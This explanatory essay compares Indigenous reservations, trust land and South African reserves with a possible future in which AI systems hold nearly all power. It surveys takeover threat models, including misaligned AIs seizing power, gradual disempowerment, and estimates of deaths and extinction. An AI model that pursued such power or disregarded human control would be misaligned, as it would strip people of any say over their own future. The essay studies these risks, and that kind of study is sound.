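# Reservations as a Model for Humanity's Fate Under Powerful AI

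## What are reservations, and what would a "preserved but powerless" humanity be?

A reservation is land that a state sets aside for an Indigenous people while claiming final authority over it. Canada and some other countries call it a reserve. The peoples who live on such land survived conquest by a far stronger society, and many kept their own governments and languages. But for long periods they could not refuse that society's decisions about them.

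In some forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the whole human species ends up in a similar position. AI systems hold nearly all the power, and humans go on living, perhaps comfortably, but cannot affect decisions about their own future. "Preserved but powerless" is a name for that outcome.

People who write about AI already compare humanity's future to the experience of Indigenous peoples, and they draw opposing conclusions, each with historical support. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites the Indigenous cultures of North America today as an example of how a culture can flourish and still have little influence. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong essay, predicts that humans will survive in comfort. A commenter under the essay cites Indigenous peoples as a reason to doubt this, arguing that humans did not care enough about them and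 questioning why AIs that learned from human data would do better.

### Reservations, trust land and wards

The American reservation takes its name from treaties in which a Native nation ceded most of its territory to the government and reserved the rest. Many early reservations were therefore land a nation had kept, not land it had been granted. The present federal definition, in the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *What is a federal Indian reservation?*, is wider and covers land that a treaty, executive order, statute or administrative action reserves for a tribe as a permanent homeland. About 326 areas meet this definition. The largest, the Navajo Nation's, has 16 million acres, and the smallest is a 1.32-acre plot in California that holds the Pit River Tribe's cemetery. Some reservations are what remains of a people's original country, and others are places the government forced people to move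 to.

The early treaties were deals with nations that Europeans could not ignore. The Senate ratified 370 of them between 1778 and 1871, according to the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Frequently Asked Questions*. Over the same period, Native populations fell, settlement spread, and power shifted toward the United States. After the Indian Removal Act of 1830, the government pushed eastern nations west of the Mississippi River. In 1838, federal troops marched the remaining southern Cherokee 1,200 miles, and thousands died on the way.

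Settlers then wanted the western land too. By 1851, according to the History channel's *Indian Reservations*, the government had nowhere left to move the tribes. That year Congress passed the Indian Appropriations Act, which paid for moving western tribes onto land where they would farm and where officials hoped to control them. As a result, according to the National Library of Medicine's *1851*, people could no longer hunt, fish and gather as they had, and some tribes came to live partly on government rations of wheat flour, grease and sugar. Congress stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871. The next year Francis Walker, the commissioner of Indian affairs, explained that the aim was to make life comfortable on the reservations and uncomfortable off them. Later policy shifted repeatedly, from breaking up reservations to rebuilding tribal government, then to withdrawing federal recognition,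 and then to supporting self-rule.

The United States holds legal title to about 56.2 million acres of trust land, while a tribe or an individual has the use and benefit of it. As with a child's trust fund, the trustee must manage the property for the beneficiary's good, and the beneficiary can sue if the trustee fails to. Trust status protects the land from state taxes and from a ruinous sale, but the tribe often needs the trustee's agreement for major uses of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Tribal Lands* distinguishes reservations from trust land, since one reservation can contain trust land, land that its Native owner may sell only with federal approval, and ordinary private land.

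A ward is a person, or here a people, whose affairs a guardian may legally decide. The idea entered federal Indian law in 1831 with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia*. Georgia had passed laws in 1828 and 1829 that divided Cherokee territory among its own counties, annulled Cherokee law and barred most Cherokee testimony in cases involving whites. The Cherokee, who by then had schools, courts and a constitution with three branches of government, sued as a foreign state and asked the Court to restrain Georgia. They told the Court that they had kept all their treaty engagements. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Native nations were better described as "domestic dependent nations". They lived on "a territory to which we assert a title, independent of their will", and their relation to the United States resembled "that of a ward to his guardian". Because a domestic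 nation could not sue as a foreign one, the Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction, which left the Cherokee without a remedy. Seven years later, soldiers came to remove them from their land.

For decades afterwards, the government treated Native nations as both treaty partners and wards. Edward P. Smith, commissioner of Indian affairs in 1873, complained that it was absurd for officials to deal with these nations as sovereign peoples while sending an agent to supervise them as dependents. The Bureau of Indian Affairs now describes the government as a trustee of Indian property, not the guardian of American Indians in general.

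Australia focused on managing Aboriginal people's lives through protection regimes, the laws and officials that govern a people in the name of their welfare while restricting their rights. Victoria set up a protection board in 1869 and New South Wales in 1883, and Queensland passed a protection act in 1897, according to an Australian Human Rights Commission timeline. By 1911 the Northern Territory and every state except Tasmania had such laws, according to *Bringing them Home* (1997), the Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission's report of a national inquiry into the removal of Indigenous children. A Chief Protector or a board controlled who entered and left the reserves, whom people married and where they worked. In some states and the Northern Territory, the Chief Protector was every Aboriginal child's legal guardian, with authority over the child's parents. The local protectors were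 usually police officers.

South Africa's reserves were largely a labor policy. The Natives Land Act of 1913 barred Africans in most of the country from buying or renting land outside the reserves, and a second act in 1936 led to reserves covering 13 percent of the country. The historian Colin Bundy, in *Casting a long shadow*, stresses that, unlike in North America, conquered African kingdoms lost land but largely stayed where they were. Their people then supplied migrant workers, whom employers could pay less because the workers' families lived in the reserves. Hall (2014), in *The Legacies of the Natives Land Act of 1913*, calls the act the cornerstone of the migrant labor system. From 1951 the apartheid government turned the reserves into ten homelands, also called Bantustans. According to the encyclopedia article *History of South Africa’s Bantustans*, one purpose was to deprive Black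 South Africans of their citizenship by assigning them to parallel "countries".

Motives were mixed everywhere. Australian settlers, for example, wanted cheap servants as well as land. But the main purpose matters because it determines what the ruling society would have lost if the protected people had disappeared. White South African mine owners would have lost their workforce, while an American government that mainly wanted land would have lost very little.

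### Enclaves, subsidies and guardians

A human enclave is the territory, resources or computing capacity left to humans while AI systems use everything else. It might be enormous by present standards. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts about 4 billion galaxies within reach of a spacefaring civilization and expects humanity to get a tiny sliver of them, with quality of life limited only by what that sliver can support. The enclave might also be bleak. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, includes the possibility that AIs boil the oceans and wreck the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, in which case the enclave would consist only of computing capacity.

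Under subsidies, humans live among the AI systems rather than in a separate territory, and their income comes from shares they own, government redistribution or a universal basic income instead of from work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the present economy is useful to people largely because it relies on their work. About 60 percent of US output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. People can buy coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their work. Subsidies let people keep buying things when their work is no longer needed.

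Under wardship, AI systems make decisions for humans, based on what they judge to be in the humans' interest. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In one, "Benevolent Dictator", an AI runs society under strict rules, and most people see this as a good thing. In Tegmark's "Libertarian Utopia", by contrast, humans and superintelligences coexist because both respect property rights, and no one has a guardian.

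A western reservation in the 1870s could be an enclave, a subsidy and a wardship at once. Its people lived within a boundary and ate rations, and officials regarded them as wards. Under AI, these arrangements could exist separately. An enclave might govern itself and receive nothing from outside, while people living on payments from the AI economy might live anywhere and obey no guardian. People in an enclave lose if someone takes the land, and people on a subsidy lose if someone stops the payments, but a ward can lose even while the guardian is trying to help.

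### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

One route to these outcomes is an AI takeover, which Redwood Research defines as misaligned AIs (systems that act egregiously against their developers' intentions) seizing "effectively all power". The definition excludes cases where AIs acquire power by paying for it and largely keep their side of the deal. It doesn't specify whether anyone survives, but the notes put expected deaths at around half of all people. If the AIs had no motive to spare people, their expanding industry would probably kill everyone as a by-product.

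The other route involves no seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, cultures and states serve human beings as well as they do. Part of the answer is deliberate control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The rest is that these systems depend on people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, firms need workers, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

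AI could gradually take away people's power. Firms hand decisions to AI because those that keep humans in charge lose out to competitors that don't. Wages shrink, and governments come to rely on AI profits, much as some oil states rely on oil and have less reason to listen to citizens whose taxes they don't need. Automated police and armies contain fewer people who might refuse an order. Elections can continue while having less and less influence over what governments do. This is also hard to fix, because redistributing AI wealth to people who have lost their wages gives the state leverage over its citizens just as it stops depending on them.

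Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, humans keep substantial wealth, and may grow richer in absolute terms, while their share of economic influence dwindles. Measured growth is excellent, but most economic activity eventually serves the AI systems' own operations, and humans cannot redirect it. In absolute disempowerment, humans struggle to secure necessities even though measured output is high. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or the supply chains for human goods decay because humans are too small a market. Some things might still be cheap, so a person could have limitless entertainment but trouble paying for food.

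The history of reservations fits this division poorly. Kulveit and colleagues use Indigenous North America as their example of relative disempowerment, but the example covers culture and not wealth. They describe richer traditional art, wider circulation of knowledge and stronger ties between tribes, all inside states where those cultures remain marginal. The reservations of the later nineteenth century look more like absolute disempowerment, with rations provided, since their residents had lost the means of feeding themselves. Hopeful forecasts tend to describe a whole people who are rich but have no influence, which is the case that reservations illustrate least well.

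The two routes also look less distinct in history than in theory. No single date marks the loss of Native power in North America. Wars and forced marches were separated by decades in which treaties stayed in force while the ability to enforce them gradually disappeared.

Sources disagree about whether humans would survive for long after gradual disempowerment. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says this is unlikely, even if developers succeed in making AI systems do what their users want. Kulveit and colleagues say gradual disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* expects humans to survive, assuming only that the AIs have a slight regard for human welfare. Much of the disagreement is about what happens to that regard under competition and over time.

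### Why survival and power are separate questions

Extinction and loss of control are separate catastrophes, and humans could survive without keeping any control. Letting humans live would require a powerful AI to give up much less than leaving them with power would.

A commenter under Redwood Research's notes gives a toy calculation that makes the gap plain. Suppose an AI counts the death of one living human as a loss of 1 unit. It values what humans would do with a star at 10 units, and what it could do with the same star at 1,000. Killing all 8 billion people would then cost it 8 billion units, as much as it could get from 8 million stars. It would give up a great deal to avoid that. But it would never hand humans a single star beyond what they need to stay alive, because each one would trade 1,000 units for 10. The AI in this example cares about people, and they get nothing except their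 lives. (The commenter thinks training has only about a 1 percent chance of producing such preferences. Redwood Research considers some small motive to keep humans alive, from one source or another, much more likely than not.)

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes the same distinction by a different argument. A superintelligent AI could cure disease or provide good housing using very little of its resources, so if it keeps humans at all, it has little reason to keep them in poor conditions. But matter and energy are finite even for a superintelligence, and a real share of the future would be a share of them. On this view, powerlessness is the deprivation most likely to last, because it is the only one that would take substantial resources to relieve.

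Another commenter replies that this balance is too delicate to last. AIs that valued humans slightly less would find a better use for the resources and humans would die out, while AIs that valued them slightly more would start to give weight to human opinions. The arithmetic above suggests a wider range, since the AI in that example would spare humans even if it had to give up as many as 8 million stars. But the calculation doesn't show that the AI's values will stay the same, and people without power could not respond if those values changed. Survival does at least leave room for a recovery. All American Indians were citizens by 1924, and they regained control of many government programs after 1975, but they did so through courts and legislatures made up of other humans.

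### Testing an analogy cause by cause

An argument from analogy infers that if two cases share some features, a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. The inference is only as good as the link between the shared features and the further one. In both reservations and a future human enclave, the rulers are far stronger than the ruled. That alone predicts very little, because equally lopsided encounters have ended in massacre, removal, reserves and citizenship. Reservations also cannot show how likely survival is, since a people that was wiped out has no reservation to study.

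History can show what kept these arrangements going or wore them down. Each of these causes is evidence about a world run by AI systems only if it would also exist there, though its absence may matter a good deal too. For example, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that mature AIs would have no use for human work and so no reason to mistreat people to extract it. That seems right, but the same lack of need would also remove one of the reasons South African employers had for wanting the reserves' population alive.

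Eight causes need this test. The value of a people's land determined how long others left them alone on it, and AI systems would have uses for land and sunlight. Need for labor gave rulers a stake in the people they ruled. Fear led governments to feed some peoples and attack others, but it is uncertain whether humans could frighten an AI. Governments kept their treaty promises for as long as breaking them would have harmed their own interests. Property law protected land when courts would enforce it, but opened the land to buyers when legislatures rewrote the rules. Goodwill led to schools and rations, but also to the removal of children. Advocates inside the dominant society sometimes blocked the worst proposals, and it is unclear which AIs, if any, would do that for humans. Finally, rulers changed, and each new government could undo the last one's protections, while AI systems might keep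 the same aims for millennia or revise them within hours.

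## What would it cost an AI economy to leave humans their land and sunlight?

How long a weaker people keeps its land has often depended on how much the land would be worth to someone else. The opportunity cost of leaving them the land is what it would yield in its best alternative use. A government that leaves a reservation alone gives up the mines and farms its citizens would have put there. An AI economy that left humans the Earth would similarly give up whatever it could have made from the planet's matter and sunlight.

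Leaving humans their land and sunlight would take up only a tiny share of the solar system's resources, since nearly all of the Sun's light misses Earth and most of the solar system's matter is elsewhere. Some people conclude from this that powerful AIs would leave humans alone.

### Earth's share of the Sun

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, tries to refute that conclusion in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He puts Earth's share of the Sun's light at about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An advanced civilization could surround the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm, and would lose that share of the light if it left a gap to keep Earth lit. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, the same share of his $170 billion,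 and argues that Arnault would not send you the money just because he can afford it.

Commenters under the essay attacked the example. One estimated that Arnault has given something like $100 million to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another objected that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift. But Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than these replies suggest. He argues that being able to afford something is not a reason to buy it. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the book he wrote with Nate Soares, compares preserving humans to keeping a pile of forty-one stones in your house, which almost nobody does even though it would cost almost nothing.

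Whether an AI would leave humans their sunlight therefore depends less on the size of the solar system than on whether it wants them to live. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, a few millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that did want humans to live could spare that much even with one planet, but a truly indifferent AI would have no reason to, however many planets it had.

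Leaving a gap for Earth might also mean giving up more sunlight than Earth receives. *Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher 2026) examines a swarm of collectors built from Mercury and placed near its orbit. If the collectors steer out of the way as Earth passes, the swarm loses about 5 parts in ten billion of its area, but each collector needs an engine. If the builder leaves a permanent empty band around the Sun, the loss is about 4 parts in 100,000. Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is much wider than Earth, so the gap would have to be far larger for people on Earth to see the whole disc. Simple geometry gives a loss of about 1 part in 70,000 for the moving gap and just under 1 percent for the band, although collectors farther out could catch much of the light that passed through and missed Earth.

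Leaving humans their land and sunlight would still require little of an AI economy, but it would take continuing maintenance. Collectors fail and drift, and Drescher points out that a swarm built to spare Earth would gradually start to shade it if nobody maintained the gap. If the swarm had no gap, people would get little warning. Each batch of collectors powers the construction of the next, so Earth's daylight would hardly change for the first 27 years of a 31-year project. Nearly all of it would disappear in the last two or three years, and the surface would freeze within months.

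Sparing Earth would also be the greatest sacrifice for an AI economy in its first decades, when Earth would still be a large part of what it had. The economy would start here, where the oceans can cool its computers and the ground supplies its raw materials. Going elsewhere first would take time, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that time is valuable to an AI with cosmic ambitions because distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. Later, waste heat would make Earth less attractive. Drescher calculates that waste heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs would warm the planet by about 0.7 degrees Celsius. That much heat is only about 90 times humanity's present energy use, so an economy that kept growing would soon have good reasons to move its heaviest industry into space.

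### Why gains from trade do not protect land

If AIs did not care about humans, humans might still hope to pay for their sunlight by trading. This hope is usually based on the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo developed in the early nineteenth century. It shows that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything.

Yudkowsky uses two invented countries to show that a country can gain by trading with one that is worse at making both goods. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labor to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia's total falls to 25 hours and Sylvania's to 45.

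The calculation assumes that Sylvania and its workers will continue to exist. It compares trading with leaving each other alone, and leaves out a third option, in which Freedonia takes over Sylvania's territory. Suppose a valley would yield $100 a year if its stronger neighbor ran it, and the people who live there can offer at most $5 a year in goods. The neighbor would gain at most $5 a year by trading with them, but $100 a year, less the cost of taking the valley, by taking it. Yudkowsky makes this point about Native Americans, whose labor was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on, and about horses, many of which were sent to glue factories once cars made their work worth less than their hay.

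To buy their sunlight, humans would have to use it to make something that an AI valued more than anything the AI could make with the same light. It is hard to think what that would be unless the AI had a special interest in human things, and in that case the argument already relies on the AI caring about them.

### How much caring would be enough?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case that even slight concern for humans would be enough for an AI to spare them, in a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares had argued that an AI with no regard for humans would kill them for their resources. Christiano replied that those resources were only between a billionth and a trillionth of what the AI could eventually have, so even a faint preference about humans, in either direction, would outweigh the material gain. A trillionth of humanity's present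 income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on strangers they mostly don't care about, and on respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano knew of no convincing account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care even that much.

Ryan Greenblatt develops this into an estimate in his Redwood Research notes on deaths from an AI takeover. AIs that were expanding their industry as fast as possible would mainly lose time by keeping people alive, because they would have to pause while they moved humans into shelters or kept the planet habitable. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could reach in the long run. The loss might be only a trillionth if they instead scanned people's brains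 and ran them as software.

Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would have at least this much motivation to keep humans alive at about 85 percent, whether the motive came from the AIs' own preferences or from deals with other powers. Greenblatt also gives a roughly 20 percent chance that this motivation fails to save people, so the chance that a small motive exists and works is close to 70 percent (0.85 × 0.8). After some adjustments, including for AIs that care a good deal more, the estimated chance of extinction through industrial expansion is 15 percent. AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them add 4 points, and killing during the takeover, to win or secure power, adds about 5. The total is a 25 percent chance of extinction if misaligned AIs take over. Expected deaths are higher, at about 50 percent of humanity, because many people could die without everyone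 dying. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the figures are useful mainly for showing which steps affect the total most.

Whether slight caring would save humanity depends on how slight it is. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts 4 billion reachable galaxies. A billionth of that is four galaxies, or roughly 400 billion stars, and a trillionth, the bottom of Christiano's range, is about 400 million stars. The AI in the toy calculation under Greenblatt's notes cares about people but would give up at most 8 million stars to save everyone, so it would let them all die rather than give up even a trillionth.

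The argument works only if the AI would devote a small *share* of its resources to humans, however large those resources became, rather than a small fixed amount. Many people do this, at least roughly, and give more as they get richer. Yudkowsky and Soares instead picture an AI that compares uses one at a time, and they hold that it would not spare the 800 gigawatts unless it preferred living humans to everything else it could do with that power. Humans would survive under an AI that set aside a share for charity, as people do, but probably not under one that put all uses in a single ranking. Christiano expects real AIs to have messy preferences, which makes the first kind more likely, but this is a guess about minds that do not exist yet. Greenblatt's 85 percent seems high given that it depends on that guess.

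Greenblatt also lists reasons an AI that cares enough about humans might still fail to protect them. If the AI is impatient for results, a month's delay may lose it more than one part in a million of what it values, rather than less than one in a billion. Such an AI might also be more willing to make a deal and less interested in taking over. Even a very capable AI might never get around to protecting humans, just as people and organizations are bad at looking after tiny priorities that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work. Such neglect would be especially dangerous if humans' sunlight depended on a gap in a Dyson swarm, because the gap needs attention for as long as the swarm exists.

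Competition among AIs is probably the most serious problem. A few days' delay would barely change the total resources AIs can eventually use, but it may decide which AIs get them. Christiano considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover: AIs at war with each other might have to grab resources from humans or develop at full speed to win. Each could prefer a world with humans in it and still be unable to delay alone without losing. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* avoids this problem by assuming that AIs are coordinated, and that humans take trivial resources to keep and pose no danger to the AIs.

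Greenblatt expects preserving the Earth to take more resources than sheltering its people, though still less than a billionth of those available. An AI that cared about humans just enough to feed them might still take the planet, much as the United States once fed the Sioux while taking their land.

### The Black Hills

The Supreme Court recounted the history in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980). The Sioux, led by Red Cloud, had fought a war to keep settlers off land that earlier treaties recognized as theirs. After the war, in the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, the United States set apart the Great Sioux Reservation, including the Black Hills of what is now South Dakota, for their "absolute and undisturbed use" and promised to keep unauthorized people out. Any later sale of reservation land would need the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men. The Sioux gave up claims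 to other territory, kept the right to hunt on some of it, and were to receive rations for four years.

White Americans had long heard rumors of gold in the Black Hills. In July 1874, Lieutenant Colonel George Armstrong Custer led a thousand men there, officially to find a site for a military post. Smithsonian Magazine's *Ulysses S. Grant Launched an Illegal War Against the Plains Indians* reports that he also took two prospectors at his own expense. They found gold, Custer reported it, and newspapers spread the word. The Newberry Library's *Black Hills Gold Rush* says that thousands of prospectors trespassed on the reservation, many of them with a popular map from the Chicago publisher Rand McNally.

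At first the army tried to keep the miners out. In September 1874 General Philip Sheridan ordered troops to use force against trespassing companies, though he also said he would support settlement if Congress ended the Sioux's rights. In 1875 the government tried to buy the hills. Sioux leaders, who knew what the hills contained, would not sell for less than $70 million. The government's commissioners offered $6 million, or $400,000 a year in rent, and the talks broke down. That November, Sheridan reported that President Grant had confidentially decided the army would stop resisting the miners, because Grant believed resistance only made them more eager.

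Many Sioux were away that winter on the hunting grounds the treaty had left open to them. In December the commissioner of Indian affairs ordered them to return to the reservation by January 31 or be treated as hostile. The weather made it impossible to return in time, and the army went after them. The Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but the army took weapons and horses from those who later surrendered, and they then depended on government food.

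In August, Congress used that dependence by resolving to spend nothing more on feeding the Sioux until they gave up the Black Hills and the hunting grounds. New commissioners arrived with a finished text, showed it only to chiefs and leading men, and collected signatures from about 10 percent of adult men instead of the required 75 percent. Congress passed it into law anyway in February 1877.

The Sioux needed special permission from Congress even to sue, and got it in 1920. They lost in 1942, filed again with a new claims commission in 1950, and lost there in 1954, but that case was reopened because of their former lawyers' failings. In 1975 a federal court called the affair a "ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" but held that the 1942 ruling barred payment of interest. Congress lifted that bar in 1978. Two years later the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the value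 of the Black Hills in 1877, plus 5 percent annual interest since then. The vote was 8 to 1, according to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*. The Sioux have refused the money, now more than $2 billion, because they want the land.

The government's obligation to supply rations had expired in 1872, yet Congress spent over $1 million on them in each of the next two years. It may have done so less out of charity than to avoid another war. Officials were willing to pay to keep the Sioux alive on land nobody else wanted, but not to forgo the gold. The rations even made the land easier to take, because officials could threaten to stop them.

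The United States as a whole could presumably have managed without the Black Hills, and for a while its army kept prospectors out. But the gold was worth a great deal to each prospector who got there first, and stopping them meant using troops against citizens, year after year, for the benefit of people who could not vote. An AI government that had promised to leave the Earth to humans might face the same difficulty with AIs competing to mine it.

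One difference favors humans. The Black Hills had a lot of gold, which was scarce, whereas Earth contains nothing comparable that an established spacefaring economy could not find elsewhere, except its life and its people. Still, the United States did not know the land was valuable when it signed the 1868 treaty, and the treaty lasted only until somebody found a use for the land. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a LessWrong essay, illustrates the temptation from the stronger side with a first-hand account of trying to play the factory-building game Factorio without harming the planet's native creatures. This worked until the only oil in sight lay under one of their colonies. The player spent a long time finding another field, and noticed how easy it would have been not to bother.

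### Raid or trade

In the economic model of *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994), whether Americans bought Native land or fought for it depended on which was cheaper. Better weaponry, for example, lowers the cost of fighting and so makes a raid more likely, according to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*.

A simplified version also shows how the price falls as the stronger side's advantage grows. Suppose land is worth *V* to the stronger side, which would win a war with probability *p* at a cost of *C*. Fighting is worth *pV − C* on average, and buying at price *P* is worth *V − P*, so the stronger side does better by buying as long as *P* is below (1 − *p*)*V* + *C*. If the land is worth 100, the chance of victory is 70 percent and a war would cost 20, it will pay up to 50. If victory is 99 percent certain and a war would cost 1, it will still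 buy the land peacefully, but it will pay no more than 2, which leaves the seller with almost nothing.

In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) examined treaties and concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less for Native land. In *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022) assembled decade-by-decade data on land cessions, treaties and population. They found that even sparse settlement nearby sped up the transfer of land, and that treaty terms got worse for Native nations over time. They read this as a steady loss of bargaining power.

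The formula does not explain why anyone fought. Both sides lose something in a war, so there should always be a price that both would prefer to fighting. Anderson and McChesney point to who paid for the fighting. Before the Mexican War of the 1840s, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. Treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. The war left the country with a standing army, so settlers could call on soldiers whose wages other people paid. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. The Mises Institute, a libertarian organization, reports the paper's estimate that the standing army added almost 12 battles a year, after allowing for population growth and newly settled land.

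However, the peaceful period ended around 1830, according to the summary in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* If so, the army arrived too late to have started the change, though it may have sped it up.

A more basic objection to counting treaties as trade is coercion. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) describes the government's dealings with Indigenous peoples as mostly coercive, even when they stopped short of war. The 1876 agreement over the Black Hills, for example, was written down, signed and offered rations in exchange for the land, but the signers' alternative was to go hungry. Carlos and her co-authors, following the legal historian Stuart Banner, prefer to place land deals on a spectrum from free exchange to theft.

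The model is discouraging for humans facing a far stronger AI economy, even if the AIs never attack. As *p* approaches 1 and *C* approaches 0, the most an AI would pay for the Earth approaches zero. Humans could raise that price only if they could make a fight costly for the AIs. If they can't, whether they keep their land depends on what the AIs want.

### Losing land without a seizure

An enclave can also lose its land without anyone breaking the law or wishing humans harm. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI systems could outbid humans for scarce resources because the systems can make more productive use of them. The supply of land on Earth is fixed, so its price rises when richer bidders arrive.

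The pressure to take humans' land and sunlight might be mild for a while. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff* assumes AIs that start out fairly kind and a legal order that treats Earth as a protected zone, and expects this arrangement to last while the solar system still has unclaimed matter. Once that runs out, growth for one party means a loss for another, and the AIs most eager to expand will by then own the most.

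A worked example shows how quickly things could change. Suppose people in an enclave rent their land and spend 1 percent of their income on it. Their income grows by 10 percent a year, which is faster than almost any country has managed for long. Rent grows by 30 percent a year, because AI firms that want the same land are growing at that rate. With a starting income of 100:

| Year | Income | Rent | Rent as share of income | Left after rent |
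|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| 10 | 259 | 14 | 5% | 246 |
| 20 | 673 | 190 | 28% | 483 |
| 25 | 1,083 | 706 | 65% | 378 |
| 27 | 1,311 | 1,193 | 91% | 118 |
| 28 | 1,442 | 1,550 | 108% | none |

The share of income that goes to rent is 0.01 × (1.3/1.1)^*t* after *t* years. It reaches 100 percent when *t* = ln 100 / ln(1.3/1.1), or about 27.6, so in year 28 the rent exceeds everything people earn. For the first 21 years people get richer even after paying rent, so anyone who judged the arrangement by living standards would call it a success until about six years before the rent exceeded their income.

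At these growth rates, each tenfold reduction in the initial rent gives the enclave only about 14 more years. If rent began at a billionth of income, roughly the share of cosmic resources in Greenblatt's argument, it would still consume all of that income after about 124 years. Growth at such rates might well stop before then, because physical limits would eventually slow the AI economy too. If income and rent came to grow at the same rate, the enclave could last indefinitely.

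People who own their land are better off, since rising land prices make them richer. They could keep it as long as the law protected their title and taxes did not rise with the land's value. But they would still have to buy energy and materials at prices that AI firms set. They would also receive ever larger offers for the land, and if one generation sold, all later ones would have to pay rent.

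## What happens to protected people when their labor is no longer needed?

A people with little money to defend its land may still have labor that the stronger society wants. South African mine owners and farmers wanted African labor so badly that the state designed its reserves partly to supply it. Once employers needed fewer workers, officials began to describe many of the same people as surplus, and the government moved them away.

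### How the reserves kept wages low

The Natives Land Act of 1913 barred Africans from buying or renting land outside the reserves and stopped white people from acquiring land inside them. The second land act, in 1936, tightened control over Africans who lived on white farms. Owners had to register them, and officials could order an owner to get rid of workers he did not need. Haysom and Armstrong (1984), in *Population Relocation and the Law*, quote the writer Sol Plaatje, who campaigned against the 1913 act and wrote that it made the African "not actually a slave but a pariah in the land of his birth".

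Pass laws extended this control to the towns. Black people had to carry a reference book, and they could stay in a city only if it showed that they had a job, a permit to look for one, or a long history there. Someone born elsewhere gained the right to live in a city only after working there continuously for 15 years, or for one employer for 10. Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organization, counted 12 million arrests under the pass laws in the decades after 1948. Most African miners therefore left their families at home, worked for a year or so, and went back.

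In a 1972 article reprinted in *Segregation and Apartheid in Twentieth-Century South Africa* (Beinart and Dubow 1995), the sociologist Harold Wolpe explained how this arrangement made labor cheap. Employers normally have to pay workers enough, over time, to live and raise the next generation of workers. But a migrant's family grew some of its own food in the reserve, and his relatives looked after the children, the sick and the old. The mine could therefore pay him only enough for one man to live on.

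Suppose a household needs 100 a month, 40 for the worker and 60 for everyone else. If the family's land and relatives supply 60, the employer can pay 40 and the household will survive. The lowest wage the household can survive on is *W* = *S* − *R*, where *S* is what the household needs and *R* is what the reserve provides. Employers understood this. In the 1940s the Chamber of Mines told a wage commission that its workers should go home after each period of service, because otherwise "the subsidiary means of subsistence would disappear".

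The system worked only while *R* stayed within limits. If the reserves had fed everyone, few men would have gone to the mines, and if the reserves had produced nothing, the mines would have had to pay wages that could support a family. Wolpe argued that the law helped keep *R* between these extremes, perhaps without anyone intending it. The ban on white buyers stopped the reserves from shrinking, and a rule of one plot per man stopped richer Africans from buying out their neighbors. The state also did very little to support farming in the reserves. In the 1920s, a family of five in the Transkei, one of the largest reserves, earned about £4 a year from selling produce.

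In time *R* fell too far, because the population grew on a fixed area of worn-out land while many of the strongest workers were away. A government commission reported in 1948 that nearly a third of families in the Ciskei reserve had no land to plant. In the example, if the reserve provides only 20, the employer must pay 80 or the family won't have enough to live on. Wolpe saw apartheid as a way to make the family, rather than the employer, bear that shortfall. The government banned strikes by Africans, refused to recognize their unions and tightened the pass laws, so wages stayed low even after the reserves had stopped making up for them.

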